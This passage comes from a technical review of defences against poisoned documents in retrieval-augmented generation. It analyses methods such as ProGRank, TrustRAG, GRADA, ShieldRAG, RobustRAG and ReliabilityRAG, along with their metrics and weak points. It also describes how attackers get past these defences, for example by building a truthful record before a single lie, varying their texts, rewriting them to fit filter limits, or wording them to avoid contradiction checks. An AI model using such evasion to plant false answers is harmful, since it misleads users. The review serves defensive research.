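| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole documents | 34.4% | 37.4% | 49.0% |

In the first kind of corruption, every source held the same documents, so the most reliable source always had the relevant one. In the second, the documents were divided among the sources, and favouring the most reliable source often retrieved a reliable document on the wrong subject. Most real collections are closer to the second arrangement, where scores rose by only two or three points. The corruption was random, so these figures don't measure resistance to an attacker.

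### Truthful for years, then one lie

An attacker doesn't need colluders if it can build up a record of truthful answers. If a source answers 200 fact-checking questions truthfully and lies only about its target, its estimated reliability is 1.0, and with nine sources it gets the maximum weight of 8. Even if the target is one of the 200 questions and the system detects the lie, the reliability falls only to 0.995 and the weight to 7.96. That is still more than the weight of 7.1 for an honest source that is right 90% of the time.

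Two such honest sources would outvote the lying one, 14.2 to 8, but one would not. The attack is therefore most dangerous on questions that few sources cover, and in a data void no other source would contradict the false answer. The attacker could also avoid the wait by taking over a source that already has a good record. Hwang and colleagues mention hacked accounts as a limitation, and since RA-RAG updates its estimates offline, a hijacked source keeps its old weight until the next update.

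Running totals have the same weakness. If a source has contributed to a hundred correct answers, one exposed lie lowers its total by only about as much as one of those answers raised it.

A system could refuse to rely on any single source, however good its record. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that accepted a claim only after two apparently separate chains had reported it. This rule cut the share of true claims accepted to 50%, because the other half came from only one source. The system still accepted every lie that two colluding sources told.

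## Detecting and demoting suspect documents from their text and embeddings

Source scores offer little protection against one false document from a source with a good record. Other defences look for signs of manipulation in a document's text or embedding, regardless of its source. Some test whether small changes to a document stop it from matching the question. Others compare the retrieved documents with one another, or measure how much of the question's wording a document repeats. These checks don't test whether a document is true, so they work only against attacks that leave such signs.

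### Matches that break easily

An attacker who optimises a passage against a retriever may produce a match that rests on a handful of tokens. An honest passage usually matches a question through many words, so it should lose less if some of them disappear. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, turn this difference into a reranking score:

1. ProGRank compares the question with the passage 20 times, each time masking random tokens in the passage and switching off random units in the encoder.
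2. Each time, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that express how fast the similarity score would change with each parameter in one small layer of the encoder.
3. It measures how well the 20 gradients agree.
4. It lowers the passage's similarity score by a penalty that grows as the agreement falls.

The measure of agreement is

consistency = ‖mean of the gradients‖ / √(mean of their squared lengths)

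where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. Two gradients of equal length give a consistency of 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A second penalty, called dispersion risk, depends on how far the most deviant runs lie from the mean. The method needs no training and no calls to a language model.

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank by giving each question its own pool of 50 honest passages and adding the adversarial ones. Against five optimised PoisonedRAG passages per question, ProGRank cut the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions from 65% to zero and raised accuracy from 29% to 60%. On HotpotQA, it cut the ASR from 96% to zero, but accuracy reached only 30%. Against LIAR-RAG, another optimised attack, the ASR on Natural Questions was again zero, but accuracy was only 20%.

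The size of the penalties may explain part of this. Under the published settings, a passage whose most deviant runs differ from the mean gradient by 10% gets a dispersion penalty of about 0.5, and a passage whose runs differ by 50% gets about 4.3. ProGRank roughly halves these penalties before subtracting them, so the two passages still end up nearly 2 points apart. Cosine similarities within one pool usually differ by a few tenths at most, so stability can easily outweigh relevance. With no attack, ProGRank lowered the F1 score on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0.30.

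Some of ProGRank's results may rest on only ten answers. Its 30% accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.483, which matches three right answers out of ten, and several of its other entries match two or four out of ten. For a competing defence, an accuracy of 23% has a standard deviation of 0.423, which is what 100 right-or-wrong answers would give. A few entries pair a mean with a standard deviation that right-or-wrong answers cannot produce. If some of these results do rest on ten answers, an ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

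Yin and colleagues also tested attackers who wrote passages to evade ProGRank, and the average ASR stayed between 2% and 3%. But all the attacks in their main comparison optimise the text against a model, and they don't claim that every adversarial passage is unstable. An ordinary false article on the right subject, like those Zou and colleagues injected, has no fragile tokens to disturb.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, propose two simpler ways to exploit fragile matches. RAGPart cuts every document into five fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings of every possible group of three. Each document therefore has ten averaged embeddings. RAGPart runs a separate search for each of the ten groupings, and the documents that appear in the most result lists form the pool. If the attacker's text fills two of the five fragments, only three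 of the ten groups contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues prove that the vote excludes the document in this case, assuming that one adversarial fragment cannot dominate an average of three. If the text fills three fragments, seven groups contain at least two of them and the proof no longer applies.

RAGMask takes the documents that the retriever has returned, masks a few tokens at a time, and recomputes each document's similarity to the question. It removes the tokens whose masking lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, then reranks the shortened documents. The weakness is that an honest passage's similarity also depends on certain words, such as a song's title when the question asks who wrote the song.

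In these experiments, the attacker took three unrelated documents per question and added text to make the retriever return them. An attack counted as successful if at least one of these documents reached the pool. The experiments did not measure the effect on the generated answers. With Contriever as the retriever on Natural Questions, copying the question into the documents succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 3% with RAGPart and 4% with RAGMask.

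With no attack, Contriever found at least one correct document for 78% of the questions on its own, but for only 54% with RAGPart and 69% with RAGMask. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe this as preserving the retriever's usefulness, which overstates the result. The RAGMask figure may also overstate how well the method preserves retrieval, because it comes from one-token masks, while the attack results come from ten-token masks. A separate test on financial questions varied RAGMask's threshold with ten-token masks. The strict setting cut successful attacks from 95% to 7% and correct retrievals from 74% to 66%. A looser setting kept correct retrievals at 73%, but 28% of the attacks succeeded.

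Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that both methods rely on added text to catch a document. A document claiming that Mount Everest is in Spain needs no added text for a retriever to return it for a question about where Everest is. Their defences suit cases such as an online shop where a seller forces an irrelevant product into the results. They offer little against the relevant but false passages used in most experiments on RAG poisoning.

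### Documents that resemble one another too much

An attacker who needs several documents for one question will often generate them with the same prompt, so they come out alike. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in the first of its two stages. It embeds the retrieved documents and sorts them into two groups with K-means, which assigns each item to the group with the nearest centre. It treats a very tight group as a likely attack. Before removing such a group, it uses ROUGE-L to measure how much wording the documents share, because honest documents on one subject can have similar embeddings without sharing many phrases.

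The table gives results for Natural Questions with five retrieved documents. The detection F1 measures how accurately the filter picked out the adversarial documents.

| Adversarial documents injected | Detection F1 | Honest documents kept | ASR, no defence | ASR, clustering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 85% | – | – |
| 1 | 3% | 86% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 85% | 89% | 93% | 2% |
| 3 | 94% | 92% | 97% | 3% |
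| 4 | 93% | 92% | 98% | 19% |
| 5 | 98% | – | 98% | 6% |

A single adversarial document has nothing to form a cluster with, so the clustering almost never finds it. The ASR still fell from 73% to 50% in that row, but the filter can hardly be the reason, since its detection score was 3%. Zhou and colleagues designed the first stage to let a lone document through to the second. There, the language model writes out its internal knowledge about the question, compares this with the remaining documents and discards those that conflict. With both stages, the ASR for one document was 9% and accuracy was 82%.

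Much of that accuracy comes from the model's memory. With five adversarial documents, which fill nearly the whole pool, the full system answered 83% of the questions correctly, although the first stage had removed almost all the evidence. The same model answered 70% correctly without retrieval. A model answering questions about a company's private files would have no such memory to use.

Honest documents can also form tight clusters. If three newspapers print the same agency story and two write their own, the agency copies are the tightest group in the pool, in embeddings and in wording. Overlapping chunks of one long document also share much of their text. A clustering filter could remove either group. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) relies on the same assumption but applies it to the whole corpus before retrieval, excluding documents that sit too close to the centre of their cluster. It could therefore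 remove honest duplicates anywhere in the collection, including those that no question would have retrieved together.

An attacker can also make the documents less alike. When Zhou and colleagues varied the prompts used to generate them, the full system's ASR with five documents on Natural Questions rose from 1% to 8%. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG on Natural Questions with a mix of documents from three attack methods, rather than five from PoisonedRAG. Its ASR rose from 2% to 13%, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 68%.

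### Documents that resemble nothing else in the pool

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. In their view an adversarial document resembles the question closely but has little in common with the honest documents, which support one another. GRADA retrieves ten candidates and links each pair with a weight:

weight(i, j) = max(0, sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)])

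Here sim(i, j) is the similarity between documents i and j, q is the question, and α is 0.4. The subtraction penalises documents that match the question too well. Suppose two honest documents have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the question. Their link has a weight of 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. If an adversarial document has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.6 to one of the honest documents, the link between those two documents has a weight of 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.04. GRADA then runs a version of PageRank on these links, which raises documents with strong links to other high-scoring documents, and keeps the top five.

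Zheng and colleagues injected one adversarial document per question. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on Natural Questions, GRADA cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 56% to 3% and raised exact-match accuracy from 33% to 58%. An ordinary relevance reranker, BGE, cut the success rate only to 47%. GRADA's calculation took about 0.05 seconds per question.

Like source-aware reranking, GRADA needs more candidate documents than the model will receive. On MS MARCO, attacks succeeded 21% of the time when GRADA only reordered the five documents the model would receive anyway, and 10% of the time when it chose five from ten.

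The assumption hurts accuracy on HotpotQA, where a question may need one document about a film and another about its director's birthplace. The second document can look as isolated as an attacker's. With no attack, GRADA lowered accuracy from 64% to 50%. Accuracy under attack was about the same, at 51%, so the attack was no longer doing measurable harm and the remaining 13-point gap came from the defence itself. A version of GRADA that measured similarity with embeddings and did not penalise documents for matching the question kept accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions at 64%, but it lowered the attack's success rate only from 59% to 49%.

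GRADA and TrustRAG can both be right about PoisonedRAG because they describe different numbers of adversarial documents. A single PoisonedRAG document is an outlier, but five form a cluster, a pattern that also appears in Zheng and colleagues' own similarity measurements. GRADA therefore fails where clustering works best, because once adversarial documents are the majority of the candidates, their links to one another can rank them at the top. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues retrieve at least twice as many candidates as they keep, but an attacker with more documents could still reach a majority.

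The evidence is also mixed on whether adversarial documents are dissimilar to honest ones. Zheng and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 between honest documents and 0.35 between adversarial and honest ones. Wei and colleagues found that a large proportion of the adversarial–honest pairs in their mixed attack had medium to high similarity, and concluded that similarity alone cannot separate the two. The Fact-Inversion documents in the health experiments would be especially hard to separate this way, because they should be very similar to the pages they copy and contradict. None of the four attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested works like this.

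### Unusual wording

The simplest test of wording is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Texts that an algorithm has optimised token by token tend to read like gibberish. On Natural Questions, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 143 for unaltered documents and 989 for documents optimised against Contriever. A cut-off between the two would catch the optimised documents, but it would miss two other kinds of adversarial document that scored lower than the unaltered ones. Documents with the question copied into them scored 119, and documents that a trained language model had paraphrased to attract the retriever scored 74. Zhou and colleagues also found that the perplexities of honest and adversarial texts overlap considerably.

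ShieldRAG gives each retrieved document a BM25 score against the question and keeps those that score between −1.5 and 2.0. According to Wei and colleagues, the upper limit guards against documents stuffed with the question's words, and the lower limit removes documents that share too few of them.

The lower limit can't work quite that way, because a document that contains none of the question's words scores exactly 0 under ShieldRAG's formula and so passes. Scores fall below zero because ShieldRAG computes each word's weight from the retrieved documents alone, and a word that occurs in most of them can get a negative weight. The documents that score below −1.5 are therefore those that repeat words found in most of the pool. The limit may well help when the pool is full of similar attack texts, but it could also remove several honest documents that all use the question's terms.

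After filtering, ShieldRAG has the language model answer from each remaining document separately to produce candidate answers. The model writes a new search query for each candidate, and the system retrieves further documents, excluding those that produced the candidates. Finally, the model discards unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with its own knowledge.

With Llama-3.1-8B and five documents from mixed attacks, the complete ShieldRAG system cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 64% to 5% and raised accuracy from 30% to 77%. When Wei and colleagues removed the word-overlap filter, the ASR was 12% and accuracy was 70%, so most of the protection came from the later steps. Under this attack, ShieldRAG was still slightly less accurate than the model without retrieval, which answered 81% of the questions correctly. The same was true on MS MARCO, where ShieldRAG scored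 80% and the model alone scored 82%. These comparisons don't show how ShieldRAG would perform on questions for which the model needs the documents.

Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the retriever and the filter's two limits. The attacker has a language model rewrite the adversarial documents, using their scores as feedback, until the scores fall within the permitted range. On HotpotQA, ten rewrites per question raised the number of adversarial documents that passed the first filter from 1.1 to 2.3 out of five. The ASR rose from 20% to 27% and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. Ten rewrites are only two per document, and the number passing was still rising. The later steps seem to have prevented most of the damage from the extra documents. The test did not cover an attacker who can also see the final answers.

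### The published results side by side

All the results below are for Natural Questions. The clean column compares performance without an attack, before and after adding the defence.

| Defence | Model and attack | ASR | Accuracy under attack | Clean questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGRank | Three 7–8B models, five PoisonedRAG documents | 65% → 0% | 29% → 60% | 18% → 23% (exact match) | 4.9 s per question in total |
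| RAGPart | No answering model, question copied into unrelated documents | 78% → 3% (retrieval) | Not measured | 78% → 54% (retrieval) | Ten embeddings per document |
| RAGMask | Same as RAGPart | 78% → 4% (retrieval) | Not measured | 78% → 69% (retrieval) | Many extra encoder runs per candidate |
| GRADA | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one PoisonedRAG document | 56% → 3% | 33% → 58% | 59% → 62% | 0.05 s per question |
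| TrustRAG, clustering only | Llama-3.1-8B, one PoisonedRAG document | 73% → 50% | 26% → 43% | 71% → 65% | 1.4 times the running time |
| TrustRAG, both stages | Llama-3.1-8B, one PoisonedRAG document | 73% → 9% | 26% → 82% | 71% → 82% | 2.2 times the running time |
| ShieldRAG | Llama-3.1-8B, five documents from mixed attacks | 64% → 5% | 30% → 77% | 79% → 87% | 4.9 times the running time |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks, models, pool sizes and rules for a correct answer all differ, and RAGPart's 3% measures something the other papers don't report. Even without a defence, five PoisonedRAG documents succeeded 65% of the time in Yin and colleagues' test and 98% of the time in Zhou and colleagues'.

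Yin and colleagues ran GRADA and ProGRank under the same conditions. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, GRADA's attack success rate was 6% and its accuracy 53%, close to ProGRank's 0% and 60%. Against LIAR-RAG, GRADA answered 63% of the questions correctly, three times as many as ProGRank. It was also about five times as fast. On clean HotpotQA questions, its F1 score fell even more than ProGRank's, to 0.25. TrustRAG needs a matched comparison more than the other defences do, because an independent audit found less favourable results for it.

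### When the filter removes helpful documents

A filter makes a false positive when it removes or demotes an honest document, and some of those documents would have weakened the attack. In the health experiments, GPT-4.1 handled a pool of two Liar passages and eight helpful ones perfectly, but it got most questions wrong when the mix was even. A filter that missed both Liar passages and removed six of the helpful ones would have turned the first pool into something like the second.

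When there is one adversarial document, TrustRAG's clustering stage almost never detects it and removes 14% of the honest documents. A pool of five often holds only one document that supports the correct answer. If the filter removes honest documents at random, that document is lost for about one in seven of these questions, while the adversarial document stays. Without the check on shared wording, the filter removed more, keeping only 55% of the honest documents.

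Clustering could also undo dilution. The helpful texts in the dilution experiments gave the same answer and often opened with the same words, so they would resemble PoisonedRAG's texts to a filter that detects groups of similar texts. To combine the two methods, a defender would have to exempt the added documents, for instance by recording which ones its own staff had supplied.

False positives also affect questions that nobody has attacked, which are nearly all questions in most systems. With no adversarial documents present, TrustRAG's first stage removed 15% of the retrieved documents on Natural Questions and 29% on MS MARCO. Suppose a system retrieves five documents per question, and an attacker targets one question in a thousand with five adversarial documents. At the lower rate, the filter would remove about 750 benign documents for every five adversarial ones it could catch.

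Whether this is worth it depends on how common attacks are. On HotpotQA, GRADA gained 18.7 points of accuracy on attacked questions and lost 14.3 on clean ones. If a share p of the questions is under attack, the defence raises overall accuracy only when

18.7 × p > 14.3 × (1 − p)

which requires p to exceed 43%. Few systems face attacks on that scale. A developer might still accept the loss if a planted answer would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. On Natural Questions GRADA lost nothing on clean questions, so there the problem doesn't arise.

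Rerankers such as GRADA and ProGRank have an advantage over filters because they replace each demoted document with another candidate, whereas TrustRAG's first stage can leave the model with very little to read. A system could also intervene only when the retrieved documents support different answers. This would leave most clean questions unaffected, but the system would first have to determine which answer each document supports, which it can't do from similarity scores.

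## Answering from each document separately, or from a consistent subset

A system can find out which answer a document supports by having the language model answer the question from that document alone. An adversarial document then affects only one answer, because the prompts for the other documents don't contain it. The system still has to combine the answers or use them to select documents that agree.

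Isolation should help most against attacks that discredit other documents. CorruptRAG's text works by describing the correct answer as outdated. When the model reads that text alone, the prompt has no other documents to discredit, and the text yields one false answer among ten. Five added texts supporting the correct answer did little against CorruptRAG in a shared prompt, but they should easily outvote it when each document is answered separately. This is only a prediction, because the tests of isolated answering described below used other attacks.

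### RobustRAG: combining isolated answers

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a system called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their 2024 workshop version answered from each passage separately. The current version can also divide the k retrieved passages into groups of neighbours in the ranking and answer once from each group. Larger groups give the model more context for each answer, but one adversarial passage can corrupt the answer from its whole group, and fewer groups leave fewer uncorrupted answers to outvote it.

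Counting votes is easy for multiple-choice questions, but for open questions a program has to count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

In keyword aggregation, a program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It counts a keyword once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. The model then receives the question and an alphabetical list of the common keywords, without any passages, and writes the final answer. A keyword is common if it appears in at least

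min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of answers that aren't abstentions.

With ten passages, this threshold is never above two, so two adversarial passages can always get their answer onto the list. One is enough if at most five passages produce an answer, counting the attacker's. The model receives the list without the counts, so its input doesn't show that eight answers supported one keyword and two supported the other. Stricter thresholds keep out more of the attacker's keywords but also remove keywords from benign passages.

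Decoding aggregation combines the answers while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes a probability for every next token from each group separately. RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the groups and chooses the token with the highest total. No probability exceeds 1, so a corrupted group can add at most 1 to any token's total. For long answers, if the top two totals are close, RobustRAG uses the token the model would choose without any documents.

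### What the certificate guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that the answer stays acceptable whatever an attacker writes in up to k′ of the k retrieved documents. Xiang and colleagues call a defence τ-robust on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the attacker could cause

where a is the reference answer and M scores an answer against it. For short questions, M is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know the whole defence, the model and the question, and may place the documents at any rank. A measured ASR applies only to the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a certificate also covers adaptive attackers.

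To find τ, a program starts from the honest passages and works out every final answer the attacker could produce. With keyword aggregation, some keywords have enough honest support to stay on the list whatever the attacker does. The program tries every combination of the borderline keywords and records the worst resulting answer. As printed, this procedure considers only keywords from the honest answers, so it seems to miss the cases above in which a keyword used only by the attacker gets onto the list. Unless the code handles these cases separately, the certificates for keyword aggregation may overstate robustness.

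The table gives the results for Mistral-7B with ten passages, one of them adversarial. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about news events, and certified accuracy is the share of questions with τ = 1. The last column shows results for an attack that uses false claims in the style of PoisonedRAG.

| Questions | Aggregation | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
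| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% | – |
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| RealtimeQA | Decoding | 62% | 37% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 62% | 29% | 63% |

Without a defence, the attack left accuracy at 16% on RealtimeQA and 41% on Natural Questions. RobustRAG withstood the attack on far more questions than the certificate covers. A cleverer attacker might reduce accuracy further, but not below the certified figure if the proof is sound. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so 38% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

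Calculating the certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known not to be malicious, so a developer can certify a share of test questions but can't tell a user that a particular answer is safe. The certificate also counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, even alongside a wrong one, as in "Everest or Fuji".

RobustRAG loses little accuracy on clean questions in most of these tests. With GPT-3.5, however, keyword aggregation lowered accuracy on RealtimeQA from 65% to 56%. With Mistral, decoding aggregation lowered accuracy by 7 points. Putting passages in groups of three recovered those points but reduced certified accuracy.

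### A vote among ten documents

The certificate is easiest to follow for a simple majority vote. Suppose the model answers from each of ten documents separately. It gives the right answer from seven, a wrong answer from one, and abstains on two. The attacker then replaces some of the seven documents that led to the right answer with documents that support the wrong answer.

| Right documents replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Result |
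|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Right answer wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Right answer wins |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

Each replacement takes a vote from the right answer and gives one to the wrong answer. With r right and w wrong answers at the start, the right answer survives t replacements only if

r − t > w + t, or t < (r − w) / 2

An attacker who can only add documents usually has a harder task, because the new documents push out the lowest-ranked ones, whatever those contain. If the two abstentions came from the lowest-ranked documents, adding three adversarial documents would remove both abstentions and one right answer. The vote would then be six to four, and the attacker would need a fourth document to force a tie. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy for keyword aggregation on RealtimeQA was 38% against an added passage and 28% against a replaced one.

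The formula doesn't count abstentions, so diluting adversarial documents with a larger pool strengthens the guarantee only if the extra documents support the right answer. Certified accuracy rose as the number of retrieved passages increased from 2 to 20, but the gains shrank beyond ten because lower-ranked passages held less relevant information. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten retrieved passages were adversarial.

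Real pools often come close to this limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, the correct answer appeared word for word in 31% of the documents retrieved with Google for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. A pool of ten documents with three right answers and no wrong ones can withstand one replacement, or two additions that push out only irrelevant documents. A pool with only two right answers can't withstand any replacement. These percentages probably understate the share of helpful documents somewhat, because some word the answer differently. But a defender who wants a guarantee for most questions would still have to add helpful documents or find a retriever that returns more of them.

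### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

Reducing ten answers to a list of keywords loses a lot of information, especially when the user wants a long answer. ReliabilityRAG (NeurIPS 2025) uses the isolated answers only to select documents, then puts the selected documents together in an ordinary prompt.

1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
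2. A natural language inference (NLI) model compares every pair of answers. Such a model classifies two statements as contradictory, neutral or in agreement.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.

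Shen and colleagues use the example of a question about the best-selling smartphone in the US in 2023. The three highest-ranked documents give "iPhone 14", "iPhone 14" and "iPhone", and the two lowest give "fakePhone". Each "fakePhone" answer contradicts all the iPhone answers, so the largest consistent set contains documents 1, 2 and 3. Without document 3, {1, 2} and {4, 5} would tie, and the method would choose {1, 2} because its documents rank higher.

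In this version, rank matters only in a tie. RA-RAG weights every vote by a reliability score that it learns from fact-checking questions. ReliabilityRAG skips this step and uses the search engine's ranking as its reliability signal, on the reasoning that an attacker should find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom, because search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to prevent manipulation.

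The method assumes that honest documents agree. On an ambiguous question, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, it would keep only the most common answer. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect several large sets of documents that agree with each other and present each view.

### The theorem and its assumptions

If the NLI model is perfect, the honest documents all agree, and fewer than half of the documents are adversarial, the largest consistent set is guaranteed to be the set of honest documents. Any consistent set that includes an adversarial document must leave out all the honest ones, so it is smaller.

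The main theorem allows for errors. It assumes that at most a fifth of the k documents are adversarial, which leaves m honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and an adversarial answer. If

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e ≈ 2.718, μ is a constant below 1/2 and δ is a small positive constant, the chance of selecting an adversarial document shrinks exponentially as k grows.

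With ten documents, two of them adversarial, μ = 1/4 and δ close to zero, the theorem's guarantee holds with up to 23% missed contradictions but only 3% false alarms. With 50 documents, ten of them adversarial, the limit for false alarms drops to 0.6%. The guarantee gets stronger with more documents only if the NLI model also gets more accurate. The model that Shen and colleagues used classifies 91% of the pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests use three labels, so their error rates are not quite ε₁ and ε₂, but 3% is a demanding limit.

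The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent. If an attacker words an answer so that the model fails to detect a contradiction with one honest document, it will probably miss the contradiction with the others too, since the honest documents all give the same answer.

Shen and colleagues' simulations with smaller pools were more encouraging. With 5% false alarms and 20% or 40% missed contradictions, the method almost never selected an adversarial document until more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were adversarial. These simulations also drew the errors independently.

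In both the theorem and the simulations, k counts only relevant documents. If three of ten search results address the question, a fifth of three is less than one, so the theorem doesn't cover even one adversarial document.

### Sampling from larger pools

Finding the largest consistent set among k documents by brute force means checking 2^k subsets. For 20 documents that is about a million, which takes milliseconds, but for 50 it is impractical. Shen and colleagues therefore take 20 random samples of two documents each, have the model answer from each sample, and look for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers.

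The sampling favours higher-ranked documents. Each document is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it, so in a pool of 50 the first has about a 10% chance on each draw and the last about 0.06%. The sampling can also use explicit reliability scores instead of ranks.

If adversarial documents hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of two is free of them with probability p = (1 − η)². With T samples, the chance that fewer than half are clean is at most

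exp(−2T(p − 1/2)²)

An adversarial document at the top of the ranking has η = 0.1, which gives p = 0.81. With T = 20, the bound is about 2%.

In practice, the protection at rank 1 was much weaker. When Shen and colleagues put an adversarial document first in a pool of 50 RealtimeQA results, it was in the selected set for 61% of the questions, compared with 12% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. The bound concerns clean samples, but many clean samples contain only irrelevant documents and yield "I don't know". The top document appears in nearly four of the 20 samples on average, which can be enough for it to be selected if most of the other 16 drop out.

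### Results with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues compared ReliabilityRAG with the keyword version of RobustRAG and with AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, two methods designed mainly to handle noisy documents. AstuteRAG has the model write down information it learned in training, compare this with the retrieved documents and choose the most reliable answer. InstructRAG has the model explain which documents are useful before it answers.

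The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. The attack replaced the document at rank 10 or rank 1 with a false one. The RealtimeQA figures are accuracies, and GPT-4o scored the quality of the biographies out of 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | Rank 10 | Rank 1 | Biographies, no attack | Rank 10 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 55% | 45% | 81 | 73 | 75 |
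| AstuteRAG | 60% | 54% | 39% | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 57% | 37% | 62 | 75 | 69 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 67% | 61 | 65 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 76% | 70% | 80 | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing on clean questions and had the best result in every column that reported performance under attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was largest for biographies, which a model can't write well from a few keywords. The biography scores are less reliable than the accuracy scores, because there were only 50 biographies and some methods apparently improved under attack.

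On TriviaQA with a false document at rank 1, ReliabilityRAG scored 60%, below AstuteRAG's 66%. GPT-4o-mini probably knows many of the answers already, and AstuteRAG can draw on that knowledge.

Another test varied the number of adversarial documents, using prompt injection with Mistral-7B. Shen and colleagues first replaced every irrelevant document with a reworded version of a relevant one. With four of the ten documents under attack, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. Accuracy would be lower with ordinary search results, because the documents not under attack would rarely supply most of the answers.

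Some of ReliabilityRAG's protection comes from leaving out some documents, which removes a lone adversarial one fairly often even without detecting contradictions. Shen and colleagues flipped each of the NLI model's verdicts with a probability of 50%, which made the graph random. With Mistral-7B and an injected instruction at rank 10, accuracy was still 51%, compared with 60% when the NLI model worked normally and 12% with no defence.

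### When the adversarial document ranks first

Suppose only two documents in the pool produce an answer, one honest and one adversarial. They contradict each other, so the two largest consistent sets contain one document each, and ReliabilityRAG chooses the higher-ranked one. If the adversarial document is at rank 1, the honest document never reaches the final prompt and the attack is certain to succeed. An ordinary prompt would at least include both documents.

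The sampling version is more vulnerable because it uses rank in every draw. With Mistral-7B and 50 documents, an injected instruction succeeded on RealtimeQA about 22% of the time at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50. At rank 1, the attack succeeded less often against RobustRAG and AstuteRAG. Shen and colleagues accept this as a tradeoff of trusting the top results. Spreading the weights more evenly improved accuracy slightly when the injected document was at rank 1 and lowered it slightly when it was at rank 25 or 50.

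Shen and colleagues chose the attacker's rank in their experiments, so the results don't show how often attackers reach the top. The experiments also don't test a search engine's own ranking, because Google's search snippets were often cut off and the team reordered them with a relevance reranker. Relevance rerankers are easy to fool, as MonoT5's preference for adversarial health documents showed. In a data void, a planted page can reach the top of a real search engine. Search rank is therefore a reasonable signal on subjects that many established sites cover, but a poor one when an attacker has picked a subject because few sites cover it.

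An adaptive attacker might also try to avoid contradictions. Shen and colleagues tested documents written to elicit an answer that names both the right and the wrong option, which the NLI model rarely flags as a contradiction. At rank 1, the adversarial document was selected for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the answering model usually picked the right option when it read such a document alongside honest ones.

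They list as a limitation that they did not test a document that leads the model to a harmless answer on its own but a harmful one alongside other documents. Such a document could pass the selection and then influence the final prompt. RobustRAG with single-passage groups is immune to this attack because it never puts two documents in the same prompt.

### PRA-RAG: a robust subset in embedding space

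Later systems try to reduce the number of model calls or the dependence on rank. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects documents by their embeddings, without answering from each document separately. It retrieves eight texts, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group by joining its three embeddings. To find the group closest to the majority, it measures the radius of the smallest ball around each group that contains more than half of all the groups, then picks the group with the smallest radius. The model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings.

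The method requires more than half of the groups to be free of adversarial texts. With K texts, groups of n and ε adversarial texts, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > C(K, n) / 2

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. One adversarial text in eight leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20. Grouping therefore makes the condition much stricter than a majority of honest texts. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as 20% poisoned, which falls between one and two texts out of eight, and with two the guarantee wouldn't apply.

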